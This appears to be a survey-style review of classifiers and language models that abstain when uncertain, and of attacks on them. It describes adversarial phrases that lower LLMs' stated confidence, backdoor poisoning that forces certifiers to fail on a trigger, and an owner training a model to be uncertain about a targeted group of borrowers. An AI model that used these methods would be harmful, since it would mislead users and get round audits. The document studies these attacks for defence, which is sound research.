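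Four of the existing methods had better robust accuracy than plain adversarial training, but all four ranked their errors less well than plain adversarial training did, both on clean images and under attack. Sournac and colleagues are therefore right that robustness and good uncertainty do not necessarily go together. However, they mistakenly cite IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP as comparatively weak on AUGRC under attack in this setting. These two have the best AUGRC values of the six existing methods, and are weak on A instead.

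The harm from poor ranking is clearest when a system must keep errors rare. In another setting, Sournac and colleagues measured the share of attacked images each network could answer with no more than 5% of its answers wrong. The share was 26% for TRADES-AWP, 23% for IKL-AT and 18% for TRADES-EMFF, although each classified about half or more of the attacked images correctly.

### Evidence in place of confidence

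Their own method, evidential adversarial training or EV-AT, replaces the softmax confidences with amounts of evidence. For each class, the network produces a number that is zero or more. Adding 1 to each gives the parameters α of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probabilities are

pᵢ = αᵢ / S, where S = α₁ + … + αₙ

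With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives α = 9, 1 and 1, and probabilities of 82%, 9% and 9%. With no evidence, each class gets a third. Evidence of 30 for each class also gives a third each, but S, the sum of the α values, is 93 instead of 3 because the network's evidence for all three classes is strong. The classifier rejects inputs when the entropy of the predicted probabilities is above a threshold.

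The training objective is

loss on clean images + β × gap between log α (clean) and log α (attacked)

The clean part rewards evidence for the right class and penalizes evidence for the others. For the second part, the program searches for the change within the budget that moves log α the furthest. Sournac and colleagues prove that if no entry of log α moves by more than ρ, then no predicted probability changes by more than a factor of exp(2ρ), which is 1.22 when ρ = 0.1. The entropy also cannot change much, so only inputs near the threshold can switch between acceptance and rejection. But training only reduces how far log α moves under the attacks it finds, and nothing guarantees a small ρ for other attacks or new images.

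Across the four ways of varying the training images, EV-AT averaged 71.8% for clean and robust accuracy combined, compared with 70.3% for TRADES-AWP, which had the best trade-off among the existing methods. EV-AT's average AUGRC was 6.5%, compared with 7.7% for TRADES-AWP. However, on CIFAR-100 with the simplest variation of images and the larger network, IKL-AT had higher robust accuracy than EV-AT, 30.8% compared with 27.8%, and a lower AUGRC under attack.

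The better ranking does not seem to come from the search for changes in the evidence. When Sournac and colleagues trained the same method with an ordinary attack on the label instead, its AUGRC in one setting improved slightly, from 6.7% to 6.4%.

### Attacks missing from the 2026 benchmark

Sournac and colleagues tested all the networks with projected gradient descent (20 and 100 steps), AutoAttack, and ordinary damage such as blur and noise. None of these tests searches for wrong answers with low uncertainty. They used the attack on the evidence only in training, and it moves the evidence in any direction, not specifically towards a confident error.

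This seems to matter, because the values of A in the table are higher under AutoAttack than on clean images, which would make attacked images unusually easy to sort. That conflicts with the statement by Sournac and colleagues that uncertainty no longer separates right from wrong answers under attack. The values are probably high because AutoAttack, like the Squares attack, often leaves an image just across the boundary.

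Their results for projected gradient descent support the same conclusion. IKL-AT classified about four percentage points more of the images correctly under 100 steps of this attack than under AutoAttack. With one of the other variations of training images, AUGRC still rose from 12.1% under AutoAttack to 14.1% under projected gradient descent, although fewer errors should lower it. By the formula above, A fell from 90% to about 75%. Projected gradient descent damaged the ranking without targeting it, as in the tests of Feng and colleagues, probably because it moves images further past the boundary.

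EV-AT's lead also shrank in this test, in which Sournac and colleagues used entropy as the rejection score for every method. Its AUGRC under attack was 13.1%, compared with 13.4% for TRADES-AWP. With a different variation of images, the figures were 13.2% and 13.3%. An attack like Feng and colleagues' two-stage attack, which first causes an error and then lowers the uncertainty, would test more directly whether EV-AT keeps its ranking.

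AUGRC is also limited here because Sournac and colleagues calculate it separately for clean and attacked images. The score for attacked images measures whether the classifier is more certain about those it gets right than those it gets wrong. A deployed system would set its abstention threshold on clean images, and the score does not show how many attacked images would pass that threshold.

### Comparing the methods

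Only Chen and colleagues directly compare several rejection methods using the same budgets, the same limit on rejected clean images, and attacks adapted to each method. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the consistency rule raised robust accuracy with rejection by about seven points over a confidence threshold. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points because the test used 1,000 images, so this gain is probably real. The difference between rectified confidence (48.8%) and the threshold (50.0%) is too small to show which is better.

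The margin rule of Laidlaw and Feizi can be roughly compared with the consistency rule. At a distance of 4/255, its robust accuracy with rejection was at most 62.9%, against 57.1% for the consistency rule with TRADES. But it rejected 18% of the clean images that its base classifier had classified correctly, while the consistency rule rejected only about 5%. The base classifiers and attacks also differed. The separate error rates for the CARL network described above are compatible with a robust accuracy with rejection anywhere from about 38% to 64%, depending on how many of the successful attacks were on images that the network already rejected when clean.

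The original results of Stutz and colleagues do not belong in this comparison because they exclude most rejected images. A score on Kato and colleagues' objective would not fit either, since that objective penalizes rejecting attacked images. Sournac and colleagues average over all thresholds, so their AUGRC figures cannot be converted into robust accuracy with rejection at a 5% limit.

At the same budget, IKL-AT and EV-AT classified about 56% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly without rejecting any, nearly as many as the best method of Chen and colleagues either classified correctly or rejected. Chen and colleagues note that the best classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard had reached about 67% by 2023. At a low rate of rejection, the quality of the underlying classifier has therefore mattered more than the rule for abstaining. The consistency rule could also be added to a stronger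 classifier, and the gain would depend on how many images lie between 6.6/255 and 8/255 from its decision boundary.

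## Attacks on the stated confidence of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It has no fixed list of classes, so a threshold for abstaining must use some other estimate of how likely an answer is to be right. A perturbation budget doesn't carry over to text either, so researchers usually require that an altered question keep roughly its original meaning.

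### Three measures of confidence

The first measure uses the probability that the model computes for each token it writes. It computes these probabilities with softmax, as an image classifier does for its classes. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 scores, and one of the simplest averages the logarithms of these probabilities. This amounts to taking their geometric mean, so an answer of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 80% and 50% scores about 71%.

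Many companies do not release token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model to write a percentage after its answer to show how confident it is. This percentage is called stated or verbal confidence. The model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer, and it may not match the token probabilities.

Agreement among repeated answers also needs only the text. A program asks the same question K times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and calculates

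confidence = (number of times the most common answer appears) / K

If a model answers the same question ten times and seven answers name the same author, its confidence is 70%. When answers are free text, the program must also determine whether differently worded answers mean the same thing. Measuring agreement this way resembles measuring disagreement among sampled networks in a Bayesian classifier, and has a similar weakness, since a model that repeats the same mistake ten times gets a confidence of 100%.

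Whichever confidence measure is used, the system declines to answer when the score falls below a threshold. *Jailbreaks for Black-Box Uncertainty Quantification in Large Reasoning Models* (Biéchy, Eichler and colleagues, September 2026) compared methods that need only a model's text. It tested them on four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, including OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5.6 Luna. Neither stated confidence nor agreement among answers to rephrased questions did much better than plain repeated sampling. Biéchy and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, has narrowed the range of these models' answers.

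A developer can also let the model decide whether to answer. The prompt in *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) asks for a stated confidence, sets out some principles of honesty, and announces a reward of 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". A model that is right with probability p has an expected reward of 2p − 1 from answering, which matches or exceeds the 0.4 for abstaining only when p is at least 70%. This is Chow's rule with c = 0.3, but a language model is not guaranteed to follow it.

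On PopQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, OpenAI's GPT-5 mini answered 97% of the questions without such a prompt and got 53% of those answers wrong. With the prompt, it answered 56% and got 36% of them wrong. A threshold on stated confidence did slightly better at the same coverage, with 32% wrong. Averaged over three models, however, the prompt was better than the threshold at withholding wrong answers while keeping correct ones.

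Zong and colleagues distinguish this kind of declining from refusing a harmful request. Safety training may lead a model to refuse to explain how to make a poison even when its confidence in the answer is high, whereas low confidence may lead it to decline to date a minor battle. A model that reliably refuses dangerous requests may therefore still guess at dates. The PopQA questions are also ordinary ones, so these results don't show whether models that decline well on them would do so on doctored questions too.

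### Lowering the stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu describe *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (July 2025) as the first comprehensive study of attacks on stated confidence. They mainly tested Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and ran some checks on the larger Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o. All four models predate 2025. The questions came from medical entrance exams, a collection built around common misconceptions, and a set of true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning.

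Some attacks changed words or characters in the question, the developer's instructions or a worked example, while an automatic measure checked that the meaning stayed similar. Others added a single phrase to the instructions, which then affected every question. All of them tried to lower the stated confidence. The average results were:

| Attack | Model | Fall in stated confidence (points) | Correct answers changed | Wrong answers changed |
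|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted word changes in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 5.8 | 22% | 35% |
| Random word changes in the question | Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 | 7.6 | 42% | 74% |
| Random word changes in the question | GPT-4o | 4.8 | 13% | 33% |
| Unoptimized words added to the instructions | Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 45% | 62% |
| Optimized phrase added to the instructions | Llama-3-8B | 10.3 | 56% | 62% |
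| Unoptimized words added to the instructions | GPT-3.5 | 0.8 | 6% | 21% |
| Optimized phrase added to the instructions | GPT-3.5 | 1.6 | 7% | 26% |

The drop in confidence of up to 30% that Obadinma and Zhu emphasize comes from a single combination of model, task and way of asking. On Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5, the word changes in the table lowered confidence on 29% to 43% of the questions, by about 18 points on those questions. On GPT-4o, they lowered it on 38% of the questions, by about 11 points.

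The high rates of changed answers also need careful interpretation. On Llama-3-8B, unoptimized words changed nearly as many answers as the optimized phrase did. Most of those changes therefore reflect how unstable this small model's answers were, and the optimization mainly affected the confidence. One of the four ways of asking samples several answers at random, which would change some answers even without an attack.

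The way the developer asked for the confidence had a large effect on the results. When Llama-3-8B gave only an answer and a percentage on the medical questions, random word changes lowered its average confidence from 87.7% to 83.2%. When it gave a percentage for every step of its reasoning and the program combined them, the average fell from 58.1% to 44.3%.

Attacks that lower stated confidence cause unnecessary abstention in a system that declines to answer below a confidence threshold. They do not help wrong answers pass the threshold, which would require an attack that raises or at least preserves confidence. Obadinma and Zhu did not test attacks that raise confidence. They expect such attacks to have less effect because the models are already so confident, but for the same reason an attacker may not need to raise confidence at all.

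Obadinma and Zhu also tested models on film reviews that other researchers had altered to cause errors, without regard to confidence. The models' accuracy dropped, but their stated confidence fell by at most 5%. Obadinma and Zhu interpret this as robustness, but it is a failure for abstention, because the new wrong answers are still confident enough to pass the threshold. In another experiment, they deleted words from the questions one at a time. Even with most of a question gone, average confidence stayed within 15% of its original level, much as image classifiers remained confident about pure noise.

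Bakman and colleagues came closer to testing the more dangerous direction by adding an instruction meant to make Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini overconfident. They then measured how well each of their uncertainty scores still ranked wrong answers as more uncertain than right ones. As with temperature scaling for images, this ranking matters more than the average level of confidence. The instruction made many of the scores noticeably worse at ranking, and on GPT-4o-mini it affected those based on token probabilities most. Scores based on agreement were more robust. They may lose that advantage if an attacker targets agreement directly, since Carlini and Wagner defeated the dropout detector for images by making its randomized networks agree on the wrong class.

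### Defences against the added phrases

Obadinma and Zhu tried four existing defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Two alter the incoming text to try to disrupt the attack, and the other two try to detect suspicious text and filter it out. They tested the defences against a more natural-sounding version of the added phrase, which is harder for a filter to recognize.

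Paraphrasing the text sometimes made the drop in confidence larger. On the medical questions, with the simplest way of asking, Llama-3-8B's average confidence fell by 34.5 points when the developer's defence paraphrased a prompt containing the attack phrase. Without a defence, this kind of phrase had lowered the model's confidence by at most 13.6 points in any setting. Paraphrasing also affected prompts that weren't under attack, raising average confidence by 24.8 points on the true-or-false questions.

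SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the text, caused smaller shifts on average, but it altered the stated confidence on 72% to 100% of ordinary questions. A threshold set without the defence would therefore no longer suit the system. In most settings, both filters let through more than half of the attacks that had lowered the model's confidence.

These results concern one small model and one family of attacks, so they do not rule out a better defence. They suggest that a developer cannot simply reuse a defence against jailbreaks, because a defence that changes the prompt can also change the stated confidence that the threshold is applied to.

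### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

A threshold chosen by trial and error gives no assurance about future errors. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that limits the selective risk for any uncertainty score. Like the method of Geifman and El-Yaniv for images, it relies on a calibration set of questions with known answers:

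1. Run the model on the calibration questions, and record the uncertainty of each answer and whether it was right.
2. For each of K thresholds fixed in advance, count the n answers that the system would accept and find the share r that are wrong.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate at each threshold.
4. Use the threshold that accepts the most answers while its upper limit stays below the target. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is out of reach.

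The simpler of their two limits is

r + √( ln(K/δ) / (2n) )

where δ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 accepted answers are wrong, and that K = 100 and δ = 5%. The limit is then 3% plus 6.2%, or 9.2%, so this threshold meets a target of 10%. Their other limit uses the exact binomial distribution and comes to just over 5% in the same example.

The proof requires dividing δ among the K thresholds, because with enough thresholds, one may look safe by luck. Dong and Shinnou's printed algorithm omits this correction and takes its thresholds from the calibration results. In the example, it would give a limit of 6.9% instead of 9.2%. A developer who wants the proven guarantee should follow the theorem instead of the printed algorithm.

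The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration questions and the new questions could swap places without changing the probabilities. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing or altering questions so that the model answers them wrongly with low uncertainty, so the guarantee no longer applies. In the example, if a tenth of the accepted answers are to doctored questions and are all wrong, while the rest keep their 3% error rate, the overall error rate is 12.7%. Adding doctored questions to the calibration set would help only as long as attackers kept doctoring questions in the same way and equally often.

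Thresholds can drift even without an attacker. Bakman and colleagues set thresholds to catch a chosen share of wrong answers on 500 calibration questions, then measured how far the share caught on 1,000 trivia questions missed the target. For Llama-3-8B, the average misses in percentage points were:

| Uncertainty score | Calibrated on the same trivia set | Calibrated on another set of factual questions | Calibrated on maths problems |
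|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 3.0 | 9.3 | 10.3 |
| Semantic entropy | 3.5 | 6.5 | 7.3 |
| Agreement, one version | 4.1 | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Stated confidence | 17.2 | 18.2 | 28.0 |

Semantic entropy groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Thresholds on stated confidence missed their target badly even when the calibration questions came from the same set as the test questions. This is probably because models tend to state a few high, round percentages, which leaves few useful places to put a threshold.

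### Abstention under adversarial feedback

Another approach uses no calibration set and adjusts the threshold while the system is in use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) describes a method that needs only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on each answer. For each question, the method draws a threshold at random from a grid, answers or declines accordingly, and then reduces the chance of drawing thresholds that would have done badly. When the system answers, the feedback applies to every threshold that would also have allowed the answer, so one rating provides information about many thresholds.

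With the usual settings, a wrong answer has a loss of almost 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0, and declining has a loss slightly above the target error rate. This is close to Chow's scoring with c equal to the target, so a target of 10% favours answering only when the answer is at least about 90% likely to be right.

Here, "adversarial" means that someone who has seen all the earlier rounds may choose the next question and its reference answer, which together determine the feedback. The adversary doesn't know which threshold the method will draw in the current round. The questions need not resemble earlier ones, so the theory covers both doctored questions and sudden changes of topic.

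The guarantee covers only the error rate over the whole stream, and it takes effect slowly. With a target error rate of 10%, a grid of 1,000 thresholds and a system that answers half the questions, the bound that holds with 95% probability is about 24% after 30,000 questions and 12.5% after a million. The guarantee doesn't limit how many questions the system declines. It also counts only the errors that the feedback reports, so the true error rate can be higher if users approve of false answers.

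Lee and colleagues tested the method by having a language model act as the adversary and choose questions for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The adversary began with hard questions, which made the system decline more often. It then mixed hard questions on which GPT-5.4 was overconfident with easy ones on which it was underconfident. Over 15,000 questions, the method kept the error rate below its target of 20%. The test did not cover an adversary that searches for altered wording that produces confident mistakes.

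The method did overshoot in a simpler test without an adversary. Lee and colleagues mixed two sets of questions in a stream of 60,000, with a target error rate of 10%. When four fifths of the questions came from the harder set, 13.8% of GPT-5.4's answers were wrong, which is above the target but within the method's bound. Across the mixtures, the error rate stayed at roughly 16% to 21% on the harder set and 5% to 7% on the easier one. A stream can therefore meet its overall target while people who ask the harder questions get wrong answers about three times as often as people who ask the easier ones.

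## What abstention costs in use, and attacks that force it

Robust accuracy with rejection counts a rejected attack as a success for the classifier, but somebody still has to deal with the rejected input. Some training objectives, such as ATRO's, include a penalty for rejection. In use, a rejection can take up a reviewer's time, delay a diagnosis or leave a car stopped at the roadside. Whether abstention reduces harm overall depends on how much harm the rejections do, how common attacks are and what the attacker wants, since some attackers are trying to cause rejections.

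### An account of harm

In this invented example, a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, an attacker has altered 100 of them, and each error counts as a loss of 100. If the classifier always answers, 90 attacks succeed. If it can abstain, 20 attacks succeed and it rejects 70, but it also rejects 5% of the 9,900 clean inputs.

| | Always answers | May abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 90 | 20 |
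| Attacked inputs rejected | 0 | 70 |
| Clean inputs rejected | 0 | 495 |
| Total cost if a rejection costs 1 | 9,000 | 2,565 |
| Total cost if a rejection costs 20 | 9,000 | 13,300 |

With the same classifier and attacks, abstention cuts the harm by more than two thirds in one case and increases it by almost half in the other. The classifier rejects 565 inputs to prevent 70 errors, or about eight per error, so abstaining reduces the total harm only if a rejection does less than about an eighth as much harm as an error. With the harm of an error set at 100, a rejection must score below 12.4.

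Abstention is less worthwhile when attacks are rarer. If 10 inputs are altered instead of 100 and the rates stay the same, the classifier rejects about 507 inputs to prevent seven errors. Abstention then reduces total harm only if a rejection does less than 1.4% as much harm as an error.

This calculation leaves out ordinary mistakes, which may matter more than the attacks. If the classifier would have misclassified 100 of the 495 rejected clean inputs, abstaining saves another 10,000 and is worthwhile even when a rejection costs 20. Geifman and El-Yaniv's CIFAR-10 figures suggest that such savings are realistic. At their threshold for a 1% selective risk, the classifier rejected fewer than four inputs for every error it avoided. An organization could therefore have good reason to let a classifier abstain even if abstention did nothing against attackers.

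The account also treats each attack as a single attempt. An attacker with a 20% chance of success on each attempt has about an 89% chance of getting through within ten, if the attempts are independent. Rejections prevent this only if somebody notices them and blocks the sender.

### Why a rejection is easier to force than an error

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) distinguishes overconfidence attacks, which lower a model's uncertainty so that its errors look reliable, from underconfidence attacks, which raise it until operators disregard the model's output. The experiments so far have mostly been on overconfidence attacks.

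Underconfidence attacks need less information. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024) gives the example of a system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's clinical data are sufficient for a diagnosis. An attacker with no medical knowledge can raise the uncertainty for every patient, because this doesn't require knowing the right diagnosis.

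Attacks that force a rejection also need smaller changes than attacks that get an error accepted. In the linear example with 3,072 pixel values, changing each value by 1/255 shifts the score by about 0.6. Suppose the threshold is 90% confidence, which corresponds to a lead of 2.2, and the right class leads by 4, or 98% confidence. To force a rejection, the attacker has to reduce that lead to 2.2, and changing each value by 3/255 is enough. To get an error accepted, the attacker has to give the wrong class a lead of 2.2, which takes a little over 10/255.

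Raising the threshold makes it harder to cause an accepted error but easier to force a rejection. At 95%, an accepted error takes a perturbation of about 11.5/255, while a rejection takes less than 2/255. The fading-confidence network of Stutz and colleagues was an extreme case, since a tiny change could make it reject almost any digit.

### Attacks that leave every label unchanged

The 2024 paper describes underconfidence attacks as investigated only in theory, but Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, had already lowered the confidence of right answers in experiments. Their attack also raises the confidence of wrong ones, and it never changes the predicted class. For an image x, it takes one step of size ε:

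x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ κ(x)) if the prediction is right

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ κ(x)) if the prediction is wrong

Here κ is the network's confidence in the class it predicts. If the step changes that class, the program halves ε and tries again. Accuracy stays the same, but the attack damages or reverses the confidence ranking that a threshold relies on.

Galil and El-Yaniv tested the attack on EfficientNet-B0, an ImageNet classifier with 77.7% accuracy. With ε = 0.005, slightly more than the smallest step in an 8-bit image, the most confident fifth of its answers were nearly all wrong. Its selective risk, averaged over all possible coverages, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. A random ranking of the answers would give about 22%, and the worst possible ranking, with every error above every right answer, would give about 56%.

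The attack was weaker when the attacker didn't know the network's parameters and calculated the gradient on ten substitute networks instead. EfficientNet-B0's average selective risk was then 18.5%, still a little better than random. For ResNet-50, it was 43.7%, far worse than the 24% a random ranking would give. The substitutes were also ResNet-50 networks, which probably explains the difference.

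SelectiveNet is a network that learns which inputs to reject while it learns to classify. In the experiment, one version answered 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and got 0.67% of its answers wrong. The attack raised the error rate to 8.29% at the same coverage. The network would misclassify 646 of the 10,000 images if it answered them all. Before the attack, about 594 of these errors were among the 2,220 images it rejected. After the attack, almost none were, so reviewers would have had as many rejected images to check but almost no errors to correct.

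Deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, resisted the attack better than a single network, and larger ensembles did better than smaller ones. Standard adversarial training did not provide significant protection.

Galil and El-Yaniv describe a lender that approves loans only when its model is highly confident that the applicant will repay. A competitor could use the attack to make the lender approve people who will default. They argue that a lender monitoring its model's accuracy would notice nothing. This is true of accuracy over all applicants, but SelectiveNet's error rate among accepted answers rose twelvefold under the attack, and a lender would eventually notice that many more defaults.

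The attack also requires knowing which predictions are right. An attacker could estimate this with another accurate model. He could also ignore correctness and raise the confidence of every "approve" while lowering that of every "refuse".

### Driving a certified system into its fallback

Some systems try to certify the network's answer to every input and abstain when certification fails. *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors* (Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz, 2021) showed that an attacker who interferes with training can make certification fail on demand.

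The attack plants a backdoor, a hidden reaction to a trigger that the attacker can later add to any input. For images, the trigger was a white 4 × 4 pixel square in the top left corner. In the version that needs less access, the attacker adds a small number of images with the trigger to the training data and labels them at random. The network cannot learn a consistent answer for such images, so its scores for the different classes end up close together. The tested certifiers use a range for each score, as in interval bound propagation. Their proof fails on these images because the ranges overlap.

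On images without the trigger, the network behaves almost as it did before, so ordinary testing doesn't reveal the backdoor. The share of images with the trigger that the certifier could handle was:

| Data, training method and budget | Attacker's access | Normal network | Network with backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, ordinary training, 0.02 | 1% added data | 88.3% | 15.6% |
| Digits, adversarial training, 0.02 | 1% added data | 92.3% | 15.7% |
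| Digits, training for certificates, 0.02 | 1% added data | 97.2% | 33.8% |
| Digits, training for certificates, 0.05 | 1% added data | 94.8% | 93.6% |
| Digits, training for certificates, 0.05 | Full control of training | 94.8% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, training for certificates, 0.005 | 1% added data | 83.0% | 40.8% |

The paper's abstract attributes a drop of up to 95 percentage points to adding 1% of poisoned data. In the results, that drop occurred when the attacker controlled the training itself, as a supplier of a finished network could. Adding data alone caused a drop of up to 77 points in the main experiments. In a separate test of how much data the attacker needs, 0.5% of poisoned data lowered the certified share from 88.3% to 8.9%, and 1% lowered it to 3.5%. That test's settings appear to match those in the first row of the table, where the figure is 15.6%, so the result probably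 varies a lot between training runs.

The fourth row probably doesn't show a successful defence, though it looks like one. The networks trained for certificates classified only 8.8% of the triggered digits correctly, on average over the five budgets tested. A certificate proves that an answer is stable but not that it is correct, so many of the certificates at 0.05 probably covered wrong answers, and abstaining would have been better for those digits.

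Lorenz and colleagues also tried three existing defences against backdoors. Removing three quarters of the units in one layer, starting with the least active, raised the certified share on triggered digits only to 38%, compared with 91% on clean ones. Two methods for detecting backdoors in a network found nothing. They look for a trigger that pushes inputs towards one class, and this trigger doesn't favour any class.

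To describe the effect on a whole system, Lorenz and colleagues use a simple formula:

average cost per input = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

where a is the share of inputs on which the model abstains. A model answers in milliseconds, while a person needs at least seconds, so the second term soon dominates. Suppose that a system receives 10,000 inputs a day and that a person takes ten seconds over each rejected one. At an abstention rate of 5%, this is less than an hour and a half of work. At 85%, it is almost 24 hours.

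To reach such a rate, the attacker has to get the trigger into most of the inputs. Lorenz and colleagues suggest how this might happen in an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. An attacker could hide the trigger in a code library that many apps use, which would overwhelm the reviewers and delay new apps and security updates. In a second scenario, a single sticker on a traffic sign could force every passing self-driving car with the backdoor to hand control to its driver.

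They conclude that a fallback has to be able to "handle the full system load", not just the occasional difficult case. This is sound advice but expensive, because an organization with enough staff to review everything has already paid for much of the work the classifier was supposed to save. Their other suggestion is a proven limit on how often an attacker can force a system to abstain, but nobody can yet provide one.

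The traffic-sign results also show how often a system may need a fallback even without an attack. On a larger network, the certifier succeeded on only 20% of clean images at a budget of 0.005, so the system would have abstained on the other 80%.

### How conspicuous forced abstention is

In *ConfGuard*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found that altered sensor readings could force an industrial maintenance monitor to abstain on about 96% of queries. They argue that such an attack is "loud" because so many abstentions reveal that something is wrong, while a wrong decision may go unnoticed. Operators know roughly how often the system abstains in normal use, so they could set an alarm for unusual rates, though Arunkumar and colleagues did not test one.

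Monitoring the rejection rate works best against an attacker who wants to shut down the whole system. A system that normally rejects 5% of 10,000 inputs a day will reject about 500, give or take about 22 by chance. An operator would notice 9,600 rejections. But 20 extra rejections are within the normal variation, and they could all be applications from particular people the attacker wants to delay. Counting rejections separately for each group or sender would help if the operator knew which groups to count.

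An operator who notices that an attack is forcing rejections still has to choose between reviewing the rejected inputs, leaving them unanswered, and lowering the confidence threshold. Lowering the threshold would let more errors through, so an attacker might force rejections first to get errors accepted later.

### Uncertainty manufactured by the owner

A system's owner, like an outside attacker, may also gain from rejections. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to avoid a certain group of customers. Refusing them openly might attract regulators' attention. The lender could instead train its model to be uncertain about them, then put them through long reviews and demands for more documents until they give up.

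They built a training method, called Mirage, that does this. Outside the chosen group, the network trains in the usual way. Inside it, the network learns to match these probabilities:

right class: b + (1 − b)/n

each other class: (1 − b)/n

where n is the number of classes and b is a small number that keeps the right class slightly ahead. With two classes and b = 0.2, the targets are 60% and 40%. The prediction stays correct, but its confidence is below any threshold higher than about 60%.

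One test used data on whether borrowers repaid their loans. The target group was people under 35 with a credit score below 600 who wanted a loan for home improvements, about 2% of the data. Accuracy within the group was 93.6% before the manipulation and 93.7% after it, and overall accuracy also hardly changed, so an auditor who checked only accuracy would find nothing wrong.

Checking calibration reveals the manipulation. A model that is right about 94% of the people to whom it assigns 60% confidence is far too underconfident. The proposed check sorts predictions for a set of reference cases into bins by confidence, then compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions. On the loan data, the gap in the affected bin was 11 percentage points rather than the 34 one might expect from these figures, probably because the bin also contained borrowers for whom low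 confidence was warranted. In a test on photographs, where the manipulation targeted willow trees, the gap was 58 points.

A dishonest lender could give the auditor false confidences, and an honest one may not want to hand over its model. The check therefore uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing anything else. The lender first commits to a particular model, which it can't later swap. It then proves that this model produced the confidences for the reference cases and that the gap in every bin is below an agreed limit, so the auditor learns only whether the model passed.

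Proving that the lender ran its model correctly would not be enough without the calibration test. Rabanser and colleagues show that anyone can modify a network to change its scores only inside a chosen region of inputs. The lender could run the modified network and honestly prove that it had done so.

The check has several weaknesses:

- The reference cases must include the targeted group. A random sample of 1,000 borrowers would contain only about 22 people from the group in the loan test, and an auditor may not know which group to look for.
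- Poor calibration can have innocent causes, so a failed check is a reason to investigate and not proof of discrimination.
- The proof is slow for large networks. It took 0.42 seconds per borrower, or seven minutes for 1,000. For a network that estimates age from photographs of faces, Rabanser and colleagues put it at 333 seconds per photograph, or almost four days for 1,000.

A lender could also make a model uncertain without harming its calibration. Suppose 60% of a group repay their loans, and the model ignores everything that distinguishes them from the rest. It can then give every member of the group a 60% chance of repaying. These predictions are perfectly calibrated, but they lead to rejection every time. They also make the model less accurate within the group, so an auditor needs to check both accuracy and calibration for each group.

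*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, adds that manipulated uncertainty can hide errors as well as deny people a service. It gives no example of a company that has done either.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

There is very little evidence about abstaining classifiers in real use. All the experiments above used research data sets, and the lenders, the app store and the self-driving cars are hypothetical. None of the studies measured how many inputs a working system passes to people, how long those people take, or how often they are right.

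A public contest might have provided some of this evidence. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed one in which a defence had to label each image as a bird or a bicycle, or abstain. The attackers would have complete access to the defence and could submit any image, with no limit on perturbation size, as long as a panel of human judges unanimously agreed on what it showed. A single confident error would break the defence. A defence could abstain on attacks without penalty, but it had to answer at least 80% of a set of clean images and get all of those answers right. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

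These rules would have tested abstention much more severely than most experiments do, because they gave attackers months to find one mistake. They also favoured the defence in some ways. The task had only two classes, the organizers excluded ambiguous images, and a defence could reject every attack and a fifth of the clean images without penalty. Few real systems would be usable with so many rejections.

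Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* invited researchers to begin with a warm-up against fixed attacks. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, lists the results, with accuracy measured at 80% coverage:

| Defence | Clean images | Rotations and shifts | Small pixel changes | Boundary attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 100% | 92.2% | 1.6% | 4.0% |
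| TRADES, January 2019 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Adversarial training, December 2019 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The ordinary network made no errors on clean images at this coverage but was almost useless against two of the attacks. The difference between the networks came from how they had been trained, which agrees with the laboratory comparisons of rejection methods. But the warm-up attacks were fixed, and the organizers expected many defences to do well against them without resisting other attacks.

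The main contest seems never to have taken place. According to the repository, the organizers are still checking the last entry in the table and preparing to launch, and it reports no results from the stage with real attackers. The code was last changed in September 2020, according to the *unrestricted adversarial examples* page on Good First Issue, an index of open-source projects. The contest therefore doesn't show whether any abstaining classifier could have survived for 90 days.

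The other large gap in the invented example is its assumption that the people who review rejected inputs never make mistakes. If they wrongly approve a tenth of the 70 attacked inputs, the seven extra errors add 700 to the cost. They might well miss that many, because only about one in eight of the inputs they see is an attack. If an attacker forces another 2,000 rejections and the staff have time for only 600, they must either hurry or leave most of the queue unanswered.

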